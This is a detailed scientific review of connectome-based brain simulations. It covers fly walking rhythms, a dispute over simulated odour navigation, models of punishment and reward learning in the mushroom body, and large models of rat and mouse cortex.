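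Some neurons in an insect's nerve cord do not spike, so Pugliese and colleagues gave each neuron a smoothly changing firing rate r:

τ dr/dt = −r + max(0, R × tanh((a/R) × (I + b × Σwr − θ)))

Σwr is the sum of the rates of the neuron's partners, each multiplied by its signed synapse count w, and b converts the total into input. The term I is input from outside the network, θ is the neuron's threshold, a is its gain and R is its maximum rate. The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron responds. Nobody has measured these properties for most of the cells, so the researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges and repeated each simulation many times.

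They activated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. DNg100, which biologists already knew as a command neuron for forward walking, was among the best. The team then silenced interneurons one by one and removed each one that wasn't needed to maintain the rhythm. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1).

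The circuit works by delayed inhibition. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2 through 539 synapses. E2 then excites I1, which inhibits both E1 and E2. Once E1 and E2 stop firing, I1 loses its input and stops too, so DNg100 can excite E1 again. The cycle repeats as long as DNg100 stays active. The same three cells occur in all six leg segments.

Pugliese and colleagues checked two predictions in headless flies. The model predicted that a stronger command from DNg100 would make the legs step faster. In seven flies, the legs did step faster as the activating light became brighter, although the difference between the medium and the brightest light was not statistically significant. The model also predicted that DNb08, whose function nobody had studied, would produce a rhythm, and activating it made the flies wave their legs rhythmically. Testing the main prediction, that silencing E1 or E2 would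 stop the rhythm, still required new genetic tools. The simulated frequency roughly matches a walking fly's 7 to 15 steps a second, but this is weaker evidence because the frequency depends on the values the researchers assumed for τ.

When Muñoz Arias applied the same rate equation to all six legs, an average of 5.25 leg circuits oscillated in MaleCNS and 3 in BANC. With leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, no more than 5% of 4,320 runs produced a rhythm. Pugliese and colleagues got a rhythm from spiking neurons, but only in the isolated three-neuron circuit. The wiring can therefore support a rhythm, but whether one appears depends on the model neuron.

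The shuffles help to show which features of the wiring the rhythm depends on. In a test where 4.75 leg circuits oscillated with the real wiring of each connectome, shuffling within cell types left between 0 and 2.75 oscillating. Keeping connections in their own leg segment during the shuffle restored the rhythm in many networks, while shuffling the synapse counts almost eliminated it. Pugliese and colleagues found that the rhythm tolerated random changes of about 10% in the counts.

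Neither model coordinated the legs. In Pugliese and colleagues' simulations, the left and right legs each had a rhythm but no consistent timing between them, and some important leg muscles stayed inactive. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) describes a separate study by Salil Bidaye and colleagues. They traced the wiring from several walking commands and found a five-neuron circuit that shares one cell with the three-neuron circuit. The five-neuron circuit excites neurons that cross the nerve cord and inhibit the matching circuit on the other side, which may be how the legs alternate. For two of the three commands they tested in headless flies, all six legs coordinated only when there was feedback from the legs.

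### Standing, walking, flight and sugar under the feet

A simulated body can supply that feedback, but the whole nervous system still did not make it walk. Muñoz Arias's fly never held itself up. Its height stayed between 0.75 and 0.86 mm, the same as with limp legs. When the program replayed a standing posture, its height was 1.1 to 1.5 mm. With all six legs on the ground, the fly stepped with one or two at a time and tipped over. The front legs alternated properly when they had sensory feedback, but the six legs never worked together.

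Flight failed in a similar way. Motor neuron spikes could make the simulated flight muscles beat the wings and produce enough lift to support the fly's weight, but a free-flying body tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. A hand-made controller kept it upright for about half a second at most, and only a trained flight controller could keep it flying. The network could steer the fly through that trained controller. In both connectomes, activating the descending neuron DNa04 turned the fly towards the side the neuron is on at about 400 degrees per second.

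These failures do not prove that the wiring lacks the necessary circuits, because the model omits much else about the neurons. The body model could also be inaccurate. In free flight, the simulated body lost half its rotation within about half a wingbeat, whereas a real fly takes about two. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) notes that body models often lack detailed muscles and sense organs, and that researchers often have to choose actuator strengths because they are hard to measure.

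The failure to respond to sugar under the feet is simpler, because the response involves neither balance nor coordination. A living fly extends its proboscis when it steps in sugar. Neither connectome reproduced this, although both responded to sugar on the proboscis. Minnick and colleagues found the same failure in BANC, where the neurons that relay the leg signal supply only 0.02% of MN9's input.

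Muñoz Arias traced the paths to see why. Taste neurons on the proboscis reach MN9 in two steps, while those on the legs take three or four and pass on 20 to 500 times less excitation per cell. In BANC, inhibition outweighs excitation for every leg. Every leg taste neuron has outgoing connections, so missing cells are not an obvious explanation. More likely, a living fly amplifies the signal in a way that synapse counts do not capture.

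### The dispute over odour navigation

Minnick and colleagues' most ambitious result is a simulated fly that finds odour sources behind walls. They connected BANC to the NeuroMechFly body and released 20 flies in nine arenas with 32 sources in all. The average fly reached 30.25 sources (95%), compared with 5.80 (18%) after their strict shuffle of the wiring and 2.20 for a fly walking at random. They write that "the navigation comes from the measured wiring."

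The body's own controller supplied the gait, and activity in the leg motor neurons adjusted the size of the steps. A hand-written rule did the steering. It compares the odour on the two sides of the head and shortens the steps on the side where the odour is stronger, multiplying them by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

Here e measures the difference in odour between the two sides. The program takes e directly from the arena and makes it so sensitive that a difference of half a per cent brings |e| almost to 1. The network supplies v, the "valence", which is the activity of the mushroom body output neurons that promote approach minus that of those that promote avoidance, divided by a constant.

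In the fly with real wiring, v averaged 1.41. When |e| is 1, the formula gives a negative number, so the program applies its lower limit. The legs on the odour side then take steps at 30% of their normal size, and the fly turns sharply. In the shuffled network, v was 0.11 and the steps stayed at 91% of normal size, so the fly hardly turned. The rule gives the direction of the odour in both cases, and v determines how strongly the fly responds.

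Minnick and colleagues had tested this themselves. When they removed the mushroom body, the fly reached none of the three sources in a smaller arena. When they fixed v at 1.44, the fly reached all three without a mushroom body, and the shuffled network reached an average of 2.55. They concede in their discussion that this test locates the problem "without showing that the connectome computes the turn". They also say there that the navigation experiments test only v, which the connectome supplies to the rule, but they make a much broader claim in their results.

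Muñoz Arias rebuilt the whole loop from the published description and ran the missing controls. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32:

| | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Mushroom body removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | 30.25 | 5.80 | 3.45 |
| Rebuilt loop | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rebuilt loop, v fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
| Rebuilt loop, odour rule off | 1.9 | – | – |

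With the odour rule off, the fly did no better than one walking at random, even though the network still produced its usual v. With the rule on and v fixed, flies with real and shuffled wiring did equally well. A fly without a mushroom body did slightly better than either.

The rebuild is inexact. Muñoz Arias guessed some details, such as the layout of the arenas, and the rebuild's score fell outside the margin set in advance for a faithful reproduction. Shuffled MaleCNS also beat the real one by 23.6 sources to 19.7, but this result means less than it seems to, because Muñoz Arias rescaled v separately for each network, which gave the shuffled one a high value. The main conclusion does not depend on the rebuild, however, since Minnick and colleagues' own tests with a fixed v also support it. Their group seems not to have published a reply by early December 2026.

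The real wiring carries activity from the smell neurons to the mushroom body output neurons, which fired 154 times per 50 ms step, compared with 7.5 in the shuffled network. Like the sugar response, this result is about a pathway, not navigation. That count hardly varied between runs, so v was close to a constant in these experiments and a fixed number could replace it. In Minnick and colleagues' learning experiments, training makes v negative and the fly turns away from the odour.

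Minnick and colleagues also recorded a fly's leg commands and replayed them from a slightly different starting direction with its senses disconnected. The fly then reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when it could sense its surroundings. The task therefore requires feedback, but that feedback acts on the fly through the same hand-written rule. *The digital sphinx* showed that a trained decoder can make a meaningless network look capable, and evidently an untrained rule can too.

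Muñoz Arias also tried navigation without the rule, using a fly that steered only through its descending neurons. It reached 5.0 sources with BANC and 3.9 with MaleCNS, and replaying its movements with the senses disconnected reached about as many. At 15 mm, the odour at the two antennae differed by less than 1%. Minnick and colleagues' rule amplifies such a difference into a sharp turn, but neither connectome produced steering from it.

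## Reward and punishment learning in the simulated fly

In a living fly, the mushroom body makes an odour more or less attractive depending on what happened when the fly smelled it before. In Minnick and colleagues' navigation experiments, the simulated mushroom body did little more than supply a nearly constant number to a hand-written steering rule. In late 2026, Asis and Minnick's group each let some of the model's normally fixed synapses change, and both simulated flies learned to respond less to a punished odour or to avoid it. Nobody seems to have published a whole-brain model that learns from a reward.

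### How a living fly learns about an odour

Each smell receptor neuron in a fly usually carries one type of receptor. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* describes how all neurons with the same receptor connect to the same glomerulus, one of 51 small clusters of synapses in the antennal lobe. Projection neurons carry the signal from the glomeruli to about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. An odour makes only 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells fire, so two odours usually activate largely different cells.

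The Kenyon cells' outgoing fibres run side by side past a small number of output neurons. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic* (Aso, Hattori and colleagues, 2014) describes 34 output neurons on each side of the brain and 15 compartments along the fibres. Each compartment has its own output neurons and dopamine supply. Dopamine neurons in the PAM cluster mostly signal reward, and those in the PPL1 cluster mostly signal punishment. If an experimenter activates the reward neurons while a fly smells an odour, the fly later approaches that odour as if it had come with sugar. If the experimenter activates the punishment neurons instead, the fly later avoids the odour as if it had come with an electric shock.

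Dopamine acts on the synapses of Kenyon cells that have just fired. Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, paired an odour with activation of specific dopamine neurons, and the synapses that responded to that odour became weaker. The average drop was about 80%, according to Medical Xpress (2015). Dopamine during or just after the odour weakens the synapses, and dopamine before it strengthens them. Handler, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct Dopamine Receptor Pathways Underlie the Temporal Sensitivity of Associative Learning*, could create an association in one trial and reverse it in the next by changing this timing.

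Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014), in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, tested what the output neurons do by putting flies in a dark arena and lighting half of it with red light that activated chosen types. Activating some types made flies gather in the light, and activating others drove them out of it. All the types that repelled flies release glutamate, and all those that attracted them release GABA or acetylcholine.

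A new odour activates most of the output neurons, including those that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. Punishment weakens the synapses that carry the odour signal to approach neurons, so avoidance neurons have more influence on the fly's response. Reward instead weakens the synapses onto avoidance neurons, which favours approach. This account is somewhat simplified, since *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity* reports that calcium signals at different release sites on the same fibre can change in opposite directions.

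### Making the model distinguish odours

A model can learn about an odour only if that odour activates its own set of Kenyon cells. This does not happen when the synapses are exactly as the connectome gives them. Minnick and colleagues presented the BANC network with two odours that shared no glomeruli. Each odour made 68% of the Kenyon cells fire, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. About as many cells fired with no odour, because activity never stopped once any input had started it.

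The main cause of the excess Kenyon cell activity was a group of excitatory local neurons that link the glomeruli. In a living fly, much of their excitation passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition between glomeruli outweighs it. The model includes only their chemical synapses and treats these as full-strength excitation, so the local neurons and projection neurons keep exciting each other. Making the mislabelled APL neuron inhibitory lowered the share of active Kenyon cells only to 42%.

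Minnick and colleagues therefore reduced the output of 105 of these local neurons to 15% of its original strength, after which 6% of Kenyon cells responded to an odour. They had decided in advance to choose a setting that brought the share of active cells close to a living fly's, so the network's sparse response is a result of tuning.

Asis found the same problem in FlyWire. Reversing the sign of 44 excitatory local neurons separated the odours but left only 0.7% of Kenyon cells active, so Asis also made the synapses from projection neurons to Kenyon cells eight times stronger. Asis reports that someone else's model of the male fly needed a similar change to 151 local neurons. The same failure occurred with three connectomes, so the models' shared assumptions are a more likely cause than errors in the maps.

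### Learning from punishment

With the odours separated, Asis kept the whole brain fixed except for 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. After each trial that paired an odour with punishment, each of these connections onto an approach neuron changed by

Δw = −η × e × d × w0

Here e is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, d is the average rate of the 12 PPL1 dopamine neurons, and w0 is the connection's original strength. The constant η is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per Hz². The connection's strength could not fall below a tenth of w0, and after each update it recovered 1% of what it had lost. If the dopamine neurons fire at 100 Hz, the connection from a Kenyon cell firing at 20 Hz loses 1% of its original strength in each trial. With recovery, it is about a quarter weaker after 30 trials.

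The connectome does not include sensors for pain or shock, so Asis made the PPL1 neurons fire at 100 Hz while the odour was present. The model reproduces what happens after a punishment signal reaches the mushroom body, but it does not produce the signal. Asis lists everything else that came neither from the connectome nor from Shiu and colleagues' model:

| Component | What Asis chose |
|---|---|
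| Weak connections | dropped if they had fewer than five synapses |
| Antennal lobe | sign of 44 excitatory local neurons reversed |
| Input to Kenyon cells | synapses from projection neurons made eight times stronger |
| Odours | one class of receptor neuron at 80 Hz for 300 ms; one class paired, one unpaired, one never paired |
| Punishment | 12 PPL1 neurons at 100 Hz, or 60 Hz when the model had a body |
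| Site of learning | only synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons, each labelled "approach" or "avoid" |
| Learning constants | η, the 1% recovery, and limits on each synapse's strength |
| Timing rule | dopamine with or after the odour weakens synapses, dopamine before it strengthens them; used only for relearning |
| Links to the body | odour to receptor firing, descending neurons to leg rhythm, and a virtual corridor |

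After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to the punished odour had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz. To compare odours, Asis subtracted the approach neurons' rate from the avoidance neurons' rate. This difference rose by 11.05 Hz for the punished odour and 1.43 Hz for an odour presented without punishment. The difference hardly changed when Asis switched off the learning rule or made it use the activity of randomly chosen Kenyon cells. Punishing the other odour instead reversed the pattern. The results were similar in all five runs, but the runs used the same simulated brain and differed only in random noise.

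The synapses changed much less than the output. On average, the changeable synapses lost 2% of their strength. Only about 6% of Kenyon cells respond to the odour, so those cells' synapses probably lost a third of their strength or somewhat more. This silenced the approach neurons almost completely, presumably because their input no longer reached the firing threshold. Synapses in a living fly seem to weaken more; Medical Xpress reports a drop of 80%.

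The spread of learning to the unpunished odour is harder to explain. Roughly a tenth of the Kenyon cells that respond to one odour also respond to the other, so some spread is to be expected. But when Asis reduced the strengthening of the Kenyon cells' input from eightfold to sixfold, the spread disappeared, even though the overlap stayed almost the same.

### A second memory, and unlearning

Asis then punished the second odour in the same brain without resetting it. Learning of the second odour reached 85.5% of the level in an untrained brain, and the first memory kept 88% of its strength. Afterwards the approach neurons responded at 1.6 Hz to the first odour and 1.1 Hz to the second, down from about 11 and 12 Hz before training.

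The size of the second memory depends on the strength of the input to Kenyon cells. Training on the second odour changed the response by 2.6 Hz when this input was strengthened sixfold, compared with 9.7 Hz at eightfold, partly because the response at sixfold was weaker to begin with. Training still removed 73% of the approach neurons' remaining response to the odour, compared with 90% at the original setting.

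The model's results also depend on whether it includes the weak connections. Without them, the second memory weakened the first more than an equal period without training did. When Asis restored them, the second memory weakened the first less than that period did, so the model can't establish whether memories interfere with one another in a fly. With the weak connections restored, the avoidance neurons also began to respond more strongly to the punished odour, whereas before only the approach neurons had changed.

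The simulation also can't establish how fast a fly forgets. The synapses kept 74% of their weakening over a pause of 30 trials, but that figure follows from the model's 1% recovery per trial (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74).

To test unlearning, Asis connected the model to the NeuroMechFly body and had it walk along a virtual corridor towards an odour. In some blocks punishment followed each arrival at the odour, and in others dopamine came before the odour. The simulated fly normally walked at 2.14 mm per second, and the first block of punishment slowed it to about 0.2. With a rule that could strengthen as well as weaken synapses, dopamine before the odour brought the speed back to at least 2.07 mm per second in each of four cycles. With the rule that only weakened synapses, the fly recovered to 0.95 mm per second after the first cycle and never exceeded 0.32 after that.

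This agrees with Handler and colleagues' finding that living flies can repeatedly reverse what they have learned. It is weaker evidence about how well the model matches a fly, because the body responded almost entirely by walking or stopping, and Asis has not released the code for this experiment. Dopamine before the odour also did not make an untrained simulated fly walk faster, even after Asis changed a setting that had kept the legs close to their maximum speed.

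### A simulated fly that turns away

Minnick and colleagues also trained their fly while it was moving, but they left out the dopamine neurons. They imposed a reinforcement signal directly on 8,377 of the 15,523 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons, choosing those in six compartments that receive punishment signals in living flies. While the signal was on, each connection lost strength in proportion to

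η × (recent spikes in the Kenyon cell) × (spikes in the output neuron)

where the Kenyon cell's spikes fade with a time constant of 200 ms. Asis's rule does not use the output neuron's spikes. *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026) notes that modellers have not agreed on this point. Some make the change depend on the two neurons firing together, while others make it depend on dopamine. In living flies the synapses weaken even when the output neuron cannot spike, so Minnick and colleagues repeated the experiment without that factor and reached the same conclusions.

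Six training episodes reduced the approach neurons' output from 103 to 37 spikes per 50 ms step and left the avoidance neurons at about 50. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33, so the steering rule turned the fly away from the odour. All 20 flies had reached the source before training, and none did afterwards.

With the original synapses, however, the fly had learned nothing about the odour. Minnick and colleagues gave another group of flies the reinforcement signal without the odour, and none of them reached the source either. Two thirds of the Kenyon cells fired whether or not there was an odour, so the signal weakened their synapses in both cases.

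Scaling the excitatory local neurons to 0.15 changed the result. Flies that received the signal together with the odour then avoided the odour, while all 20 that received the signal alone still reached the source. The arena activated every receptor neuron, so 68% of Kenyon cells fired during the odour. The flies still learned because only 12% fired without it. The task did not need a sparse code, since the fly only had to distinguish an odour from no odour.

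Minnick and colleagues tested the network without the body to see whether it could distinguish between odours. At the stronger of two training strengths, the response to an odour that shared no glomeruli with the trained one weakened 28% as much as the response to the trained odour. This rose to 86% when the odours shared two of their five glomeruli, and to about 100% when they shared four. Living flies also generalise more between similar odours. With the original synapses, the responses to both odours fell equally, regardless of how many glomeruli they shared.

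The change from approach to avoidance also depends on how the modellers read the output neurons. When Minnick and colleagues added up all the output neurons' spikes instead of subtracting avoidance from approach, training weakened the same synapses but all 20 simulated flies still reached the source. The result therefore requires both the wiring and the labels identifying which neurons promote approach, which came from experiments on living flies and from the neurons' transmitters.

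### From sugar to the reward neurons

Asis could not test reward learning, because sugar did not activate the model's PAM neurons. Making them fire by hand, as Asis did with the PPL1 neurons, would probably not have worked at the same settings. Reward weakens synapses onto avoidance neurons, but those neurons responded to the odour at only about 0.2 Hz, so there was almost no response to reduce.

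*From perception to valence* (Christie, Dadyala and colleagues, 2025) traces a route from sweet taste to the PAM neurons. The researchers first used light to activate different sets of neurons in living flies from 241 genetically engineered lines, looking for sets whose activation attracted or repelled the flies. One search led to Fox, a pair of neurons in the lower part of the brain, where taste signals arrive. Flies with active Fox neurons ate and drank more. They also consumed more agar containing moderate amounts of bitter quinine, but not high amounts, and learned to prefer an odour that had accompanied Fox activation.

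When Christie and colleagues activated the feeding command neuron Fdg, flies ate more and gathered where the light was on, but formed no memory of an accompanying odour. Making a fly eat, or even attracting it to a place, is therefore not enough to teach it that an odour is good. When they activated Fox while blocking the PAM neurons, the flies still ate more but no longer learned, so the learning and feeding signals separate somewhere after Fox.

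Using Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Christie and colleagues found that stimulating the taste pathway made PAM neurons fire, and that silencing Fox almost abolished this response. Silencing CB0233, a single type of neuron between Fox and the PAM neurons, also blocked it. Experiments in living flies supported the model's predictions. Activating Fox produced calcium signals in PAM neurons, and blocking either Fox or CB0233 impaired learning when the reward was light activation of sweet-sensing neurons.

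Christie and colleagues had to raise the strength per synapse from 0.275 mV to between 0.37 and 0.39 mV to get this response. At 0.39 mV, a single spike needs about 114 synapses to fire a resting neuron, instead of 162. Shiu and colleagues had tested the model's accuracy only up to a 30% increase, which is 0.36 mV. Christie and colleagues also stimulated both the sweet-sensing neurons and interneurons further along the taste pathway, so the signal did not have to travel the whole pathway through the simulation. They counted a PAM neuron as active if it fired at all, which is weak evidence that the dopamine signal would be strong enough for learning.

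When Asis repeated the protocol, far fewer PAM neurons responded. Silencing Fox did not reduce that number, so the few responses probably came from bursts of activity across the whole brain. Restoring the weak connections did not help. The experiments in living flies still support the route through Fox, but it remains unclear whether the brain model can reproduce it.

Even if the brain model can reproduce this route, it would cover only the effects of sweet taste. Huetteroth and colleagues found that the long-term value of a nutritious sugar depends on different dopamine neurons. The response to sweetness can also change with diet. *The Neural Correlations of Olfactory Associative Reward Memories in Drosophila* describes weaker responses to sugar in one group of PAM neurons when flies have been living on sugary food. A model with fixed synapses along the taste pathway cannot reproduce this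 change.

### Does the measured wiring help the model learn?

Asis attributes the odour-specific learning to the structure of the connectome, but did not run the model with shuffled connections. Yeyuan Liu's *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* compares real and shuffled connections in a smaller model of the mushroom body alone. The model had to learn 60 odours in turn, each randomly paired with reward or punishment, and then recall the outcome paired with each. The connectome does not determine seven of the model's settings, such as how many Kenyon cells fire and how fast synapses change, so Liu tested 200 combinations of them.

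Liu compared real and shuffled networks in three ways:

- **P1, shared tuning.** Find settings at which the real wiring learns well, then give the shuffled wiring the same settings.
- **P2, separate tuning.** Find the best settings for each wiring and compare their best results.
- **P3, separate tuning within measured limits.** Do the same, but use only settings that agree with data from living flies.

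Most connectome studies use something like P1, which can favour the real wiring even if it is no better. In symbols, P1 measures the average of

S_real − S_shuffled, given that L_real ≥ c

where S is how much each network remembers, L is how well it learns, and c is the standard that the modeller sets for successful learning. Suppose both wirings are equally good on average but do well at different settings. Choosing only the settings where the real one succeeds will then make it look better. Liu measured this bias by comparing pairs of shuffled networks and calling one of each pair "real". The "real" network came out ahead by about 0.016, where a score of 1 means perfect recall.

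The table shows the advantage of the real wiring on the same scale:

| Feature of the wiring | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Kenyon cells' connections to output neurons | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

Separate dopamine pathways helped under every protocol, so the result does not depend on how the modeller tunes the network. This benefit is expected, because without separate pathways reward and punishment would weaken many of the same synapses and would be hard to distinguish. Asis's model sent the same dopamine signal to every approach neuron, so it did not use the detailed map of which dopamine neurons supply which compartment.

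The apparent advantage of the Kenyon cells' output wiring depends on what proportion of the active cells are of the α′β′ type, which the connectome does not record. This type, one of three main ones, makes up 18% of all Kenyon cells. The real wiring did better when α′β′ cells were less than about 15% of the active cells, and worse when they were more than about 22%. The proportion made little difference to the shuffled networks because they mixed the types' outputs. Requiring the real network to learn well favours settings with few active α′β′ cells, which explains much of its success under P1.

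Separate tuning did not solve the problem, because P2 could still select a mixture of active cells not found in flies. Imaging suggests that α′β′ cells make up about 44% of the active Kenyon cells. At that level, the two kinds of shuffled network learned in about 30% of settings and the real network almost never did, even though living flies with that mixture do learn.

Liu also shuffled the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells, which matter most for Asis's claim. This made no clear difference in 99% of settings. These connections vary from fly to fly, and earlier experiments suggest that they are largely random. Odour-specific learning in Asis's model therefore probably needs wiring that gives each odour a reasonably distinct set of Kenyon cells, but many arrangements other than the measured one would work equally well.

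### What ran and what the modellers supplied

Each of the whole-brain models includes only part of the path from a rewarding or punishing event to a change in behaviour:

| Step | What the measured wiring did | What modellers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Odour to Kenyon cells | carried the signal in both learning models | changes to synapses in the antennal lobe, and for Asis stronger input to Kenyon cells |
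| Sugar to PAM neurons | carried it in Christie and colleagues' simulation, but not in Asis's repeat | stronger synapses and direct stimulation of taste interneurons |
| Shock to PPL1 neurons | nothing | direct stimulation of PPL1 neurons, or a reinforcement signal without them |
| Dopamine changing synapses | supplied the synapses' starting strengths | the learning rule, its constants and the choice of synapses |
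| Kenyon cells to output neurons | carried the learned response | labels for approach and avoidance |
| Output neurons to movement | carried it to descending neurons in Asis's model | leg controllers, and the steering rule in Minnick and colleagues' model |
| Hunger and nutrient value | nothing | nothing |

For reward, researchers have simulated only the route from sweet taste to the PAM neurons, and that result is disputed. Nobody has connected this route to synapses that change. The learning experiments all used punishment and the simplest form of teaching signal, in which the modeller specified by hand both when the signal arrived and how it changed synapses.

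None of these models shows motivation. The simulated flies stop or turn away after training, but they have no internal need that changes whether they pursue an odour. In Christie and colleagues' living flies, activating the Fox neurons increased drinking, but how much the flies drank still depended on how long they had gone without water. A model that included thirst and a working route to the PAM neurons might reproduce that result. It would also have to reproduce the effect of blocking the PAM neurons, after which a fly with active Fox neurons still eats more but learns nothing about the odour.

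## Simulations of mammalian cortex

The fly models use measured wiring, but modellers of the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, had to infer most of theirs because nobody had yet mapped a whole mammalian brain synapse by synapse. In May 2026, the Allen Institute said complete brain maps still extended only as far as the adult fruit fly.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly's. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says that proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy, on protein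 "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and on PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

The lower figure looks optimistic. Schons estimates that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, so even with an eightyfold saving, the whole brain would cost almost $900 million. The barcodes would have to eliminate most of that remaining cost. Their developer, the non-profit E11 Bio (2024), forecast that they would cut the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least a hundredfold. Later in his essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The US government's programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, has a slower timetable, aiming to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s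 for about $1 billion, though he says it could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer.

None of the cortical models described here has a body, a path from a sense organ to a muscle, or the midbrain neurons that supply the cortex with dopamine, so they cannot reproduce reflex or reward circuits. They do show how much a modeller can reproduce with inferred wiring, which larger mammalian models will depend on for years.

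### Blue Brain's rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005 under the neurobiologist Henry Markram to build a biologically detailed simulation of the brain. Its first major result was a model of a piece of rat cortex the size of a grain of sand, from the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers and other parts of the body. In *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) simulated about 31,000 neurons with realistic branching shapes.

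Nobody had traced the connections between these neurons, so the team placed digital copies of real neurons in a virtual block of tissue, and software found where the axon (outgoing fibre) of one came close to a dendrite (receiving branch) of another. Many such contacts are not synapses, so the software kept only enough to match two measurements from real tissue: how densely synapses occur along an axon, and how many synapses one neuron typically makes onto another. This left about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses. The method captures the effect of a neuron's shape and position, but misses any preference for particular partners that these do not explain.

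Markram and colleagues report that the model reproduced a range of laboratory experiments "without parameter tuning". They fitted the electrical properties of single neurons to recordings but did not then adjust the network to produce the right activity. Simulated whisker movements produced responses like those in real experiments. The network could also switch sharply between a state in which neurons fired together and one in which they fired independently.

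Critics doubted that the detail in Markram's model had taught anyone much. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, whose own brain model, Spaun, used 2.5 million much simpler neurons, said the complexity of Markram's model "far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured", according to Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*. Markram replied that his model was an imperfect first draft. It had no glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and its synapses did not change with experience.

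### Replacing the input from the rest of the brain

The group's later model, described in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026), is about 140 times larger. It simulates 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses across eight neighbouring areas of rat cortex. As in the earlier model, nearby neurons connect where their branches overlap. For longer connections, the model uses data on which areas and layers project to each other.

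At first the model produced no activity, because most of the synapses on a cortical neuron come from cells outside the modelled tissue. Isbister and colleagues estimate that the full model contains about a third of the synapses its neurons would have in the brain, and that the smaller block they used for most experiments contains about an eighth.

They replaced the missing input with noise, by giving each neuron an extra electrical conductance g that wanders around an average value:

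dg = (μ − g) dt/τ + σ √(2/τ) dW

Here μ is the average, σ is the typical size of the fluctuations, τ sets how quickly g returns to the average, and dW is a small random step. An algorithm adjusted μ for each of nine groups of neurons until the groups fired at a chosen fraction of the rates recorded in living animals. The target was a fraction because such recordings overestimate average rates by an unknown amount. A tenth parameter set the ratio of σ to μ. The team did not adjust the synapse strengths, which it had already set from recordings of pairs of cells.

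Ten fitted numbers are few for a model of this size, and some evidence suggests that the noise replaces missing real input, since the groups that needed the most noise were also those with the most missing synapses. With the noise added, the model reproduced the timing of responses to whisker stimuli to within milliseconds. The team also recreated five laboratory experiments. Two of them had helped to calibrate the model, so the other three are better evidence of its accuracy.

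Isbister and colleagues built a second version of the wiring, in which each type of inhibitory neuron connected preferentially to the targets that electron microscopy had shown for it. Inhibitory neurons then received more inhibition and needed more outside input to fire at the recorded rates. Responses to a stimulus grew in the upper layers and shrank in the deeper ones. The wiring rules therefore affect how the model responds. But average firing rates are poor evidence for one set of rules over another, because the modeller can adjust the outside input to compensate.

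A reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* objected that none of the simulations corresponded to an animal performing a task or feeling a realistic touch. The reviewer also pointed out that the team had compared the model mostly with recordings from the whisker area, the one part of this cortex that the model leaves out. The team replied that they knew of no similar recordings from the areas they had modelled. The reviewer also worried that the network tended towards synchronised bursts resembling epilepsy. In the team's tests of spontaneous activity, one of 60 combinations of settings produced such bursts.

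### The Allen Institute's visual cortex

The Allen Institute models the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The original version has 230,924 neurons. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* describes a core of 51,978 detailed neurons, each with many compartments, surrounded by leaky integrate-and-fire neurons like those in the fly models. The modellers drew the connections at random. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* explains that the chance of two neurons connecting depends on their classes and layers and falls with the distance between them.

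A cortical model that draws its connections by cell type has wiring roughly like the fly's after Muñoz Arias shuffled it within cell types. The fly's feeding response survived that shuffle, but its walking rhythm mostly did not. By analogy, the V1 model may reproduce whatever depends on how cell types connect, but it is unlikely to reproduce anything that depends on exactly which individual cells connect.

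Some properties of visual cortex may not depend much on the wiring. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* presents an earlier Allen model of a single layer, with 45,000 neurons. How well the model matched recordings depended on the rules for connecting neurons, but a drastically simplified version still performed satisfactorily on many measurements.

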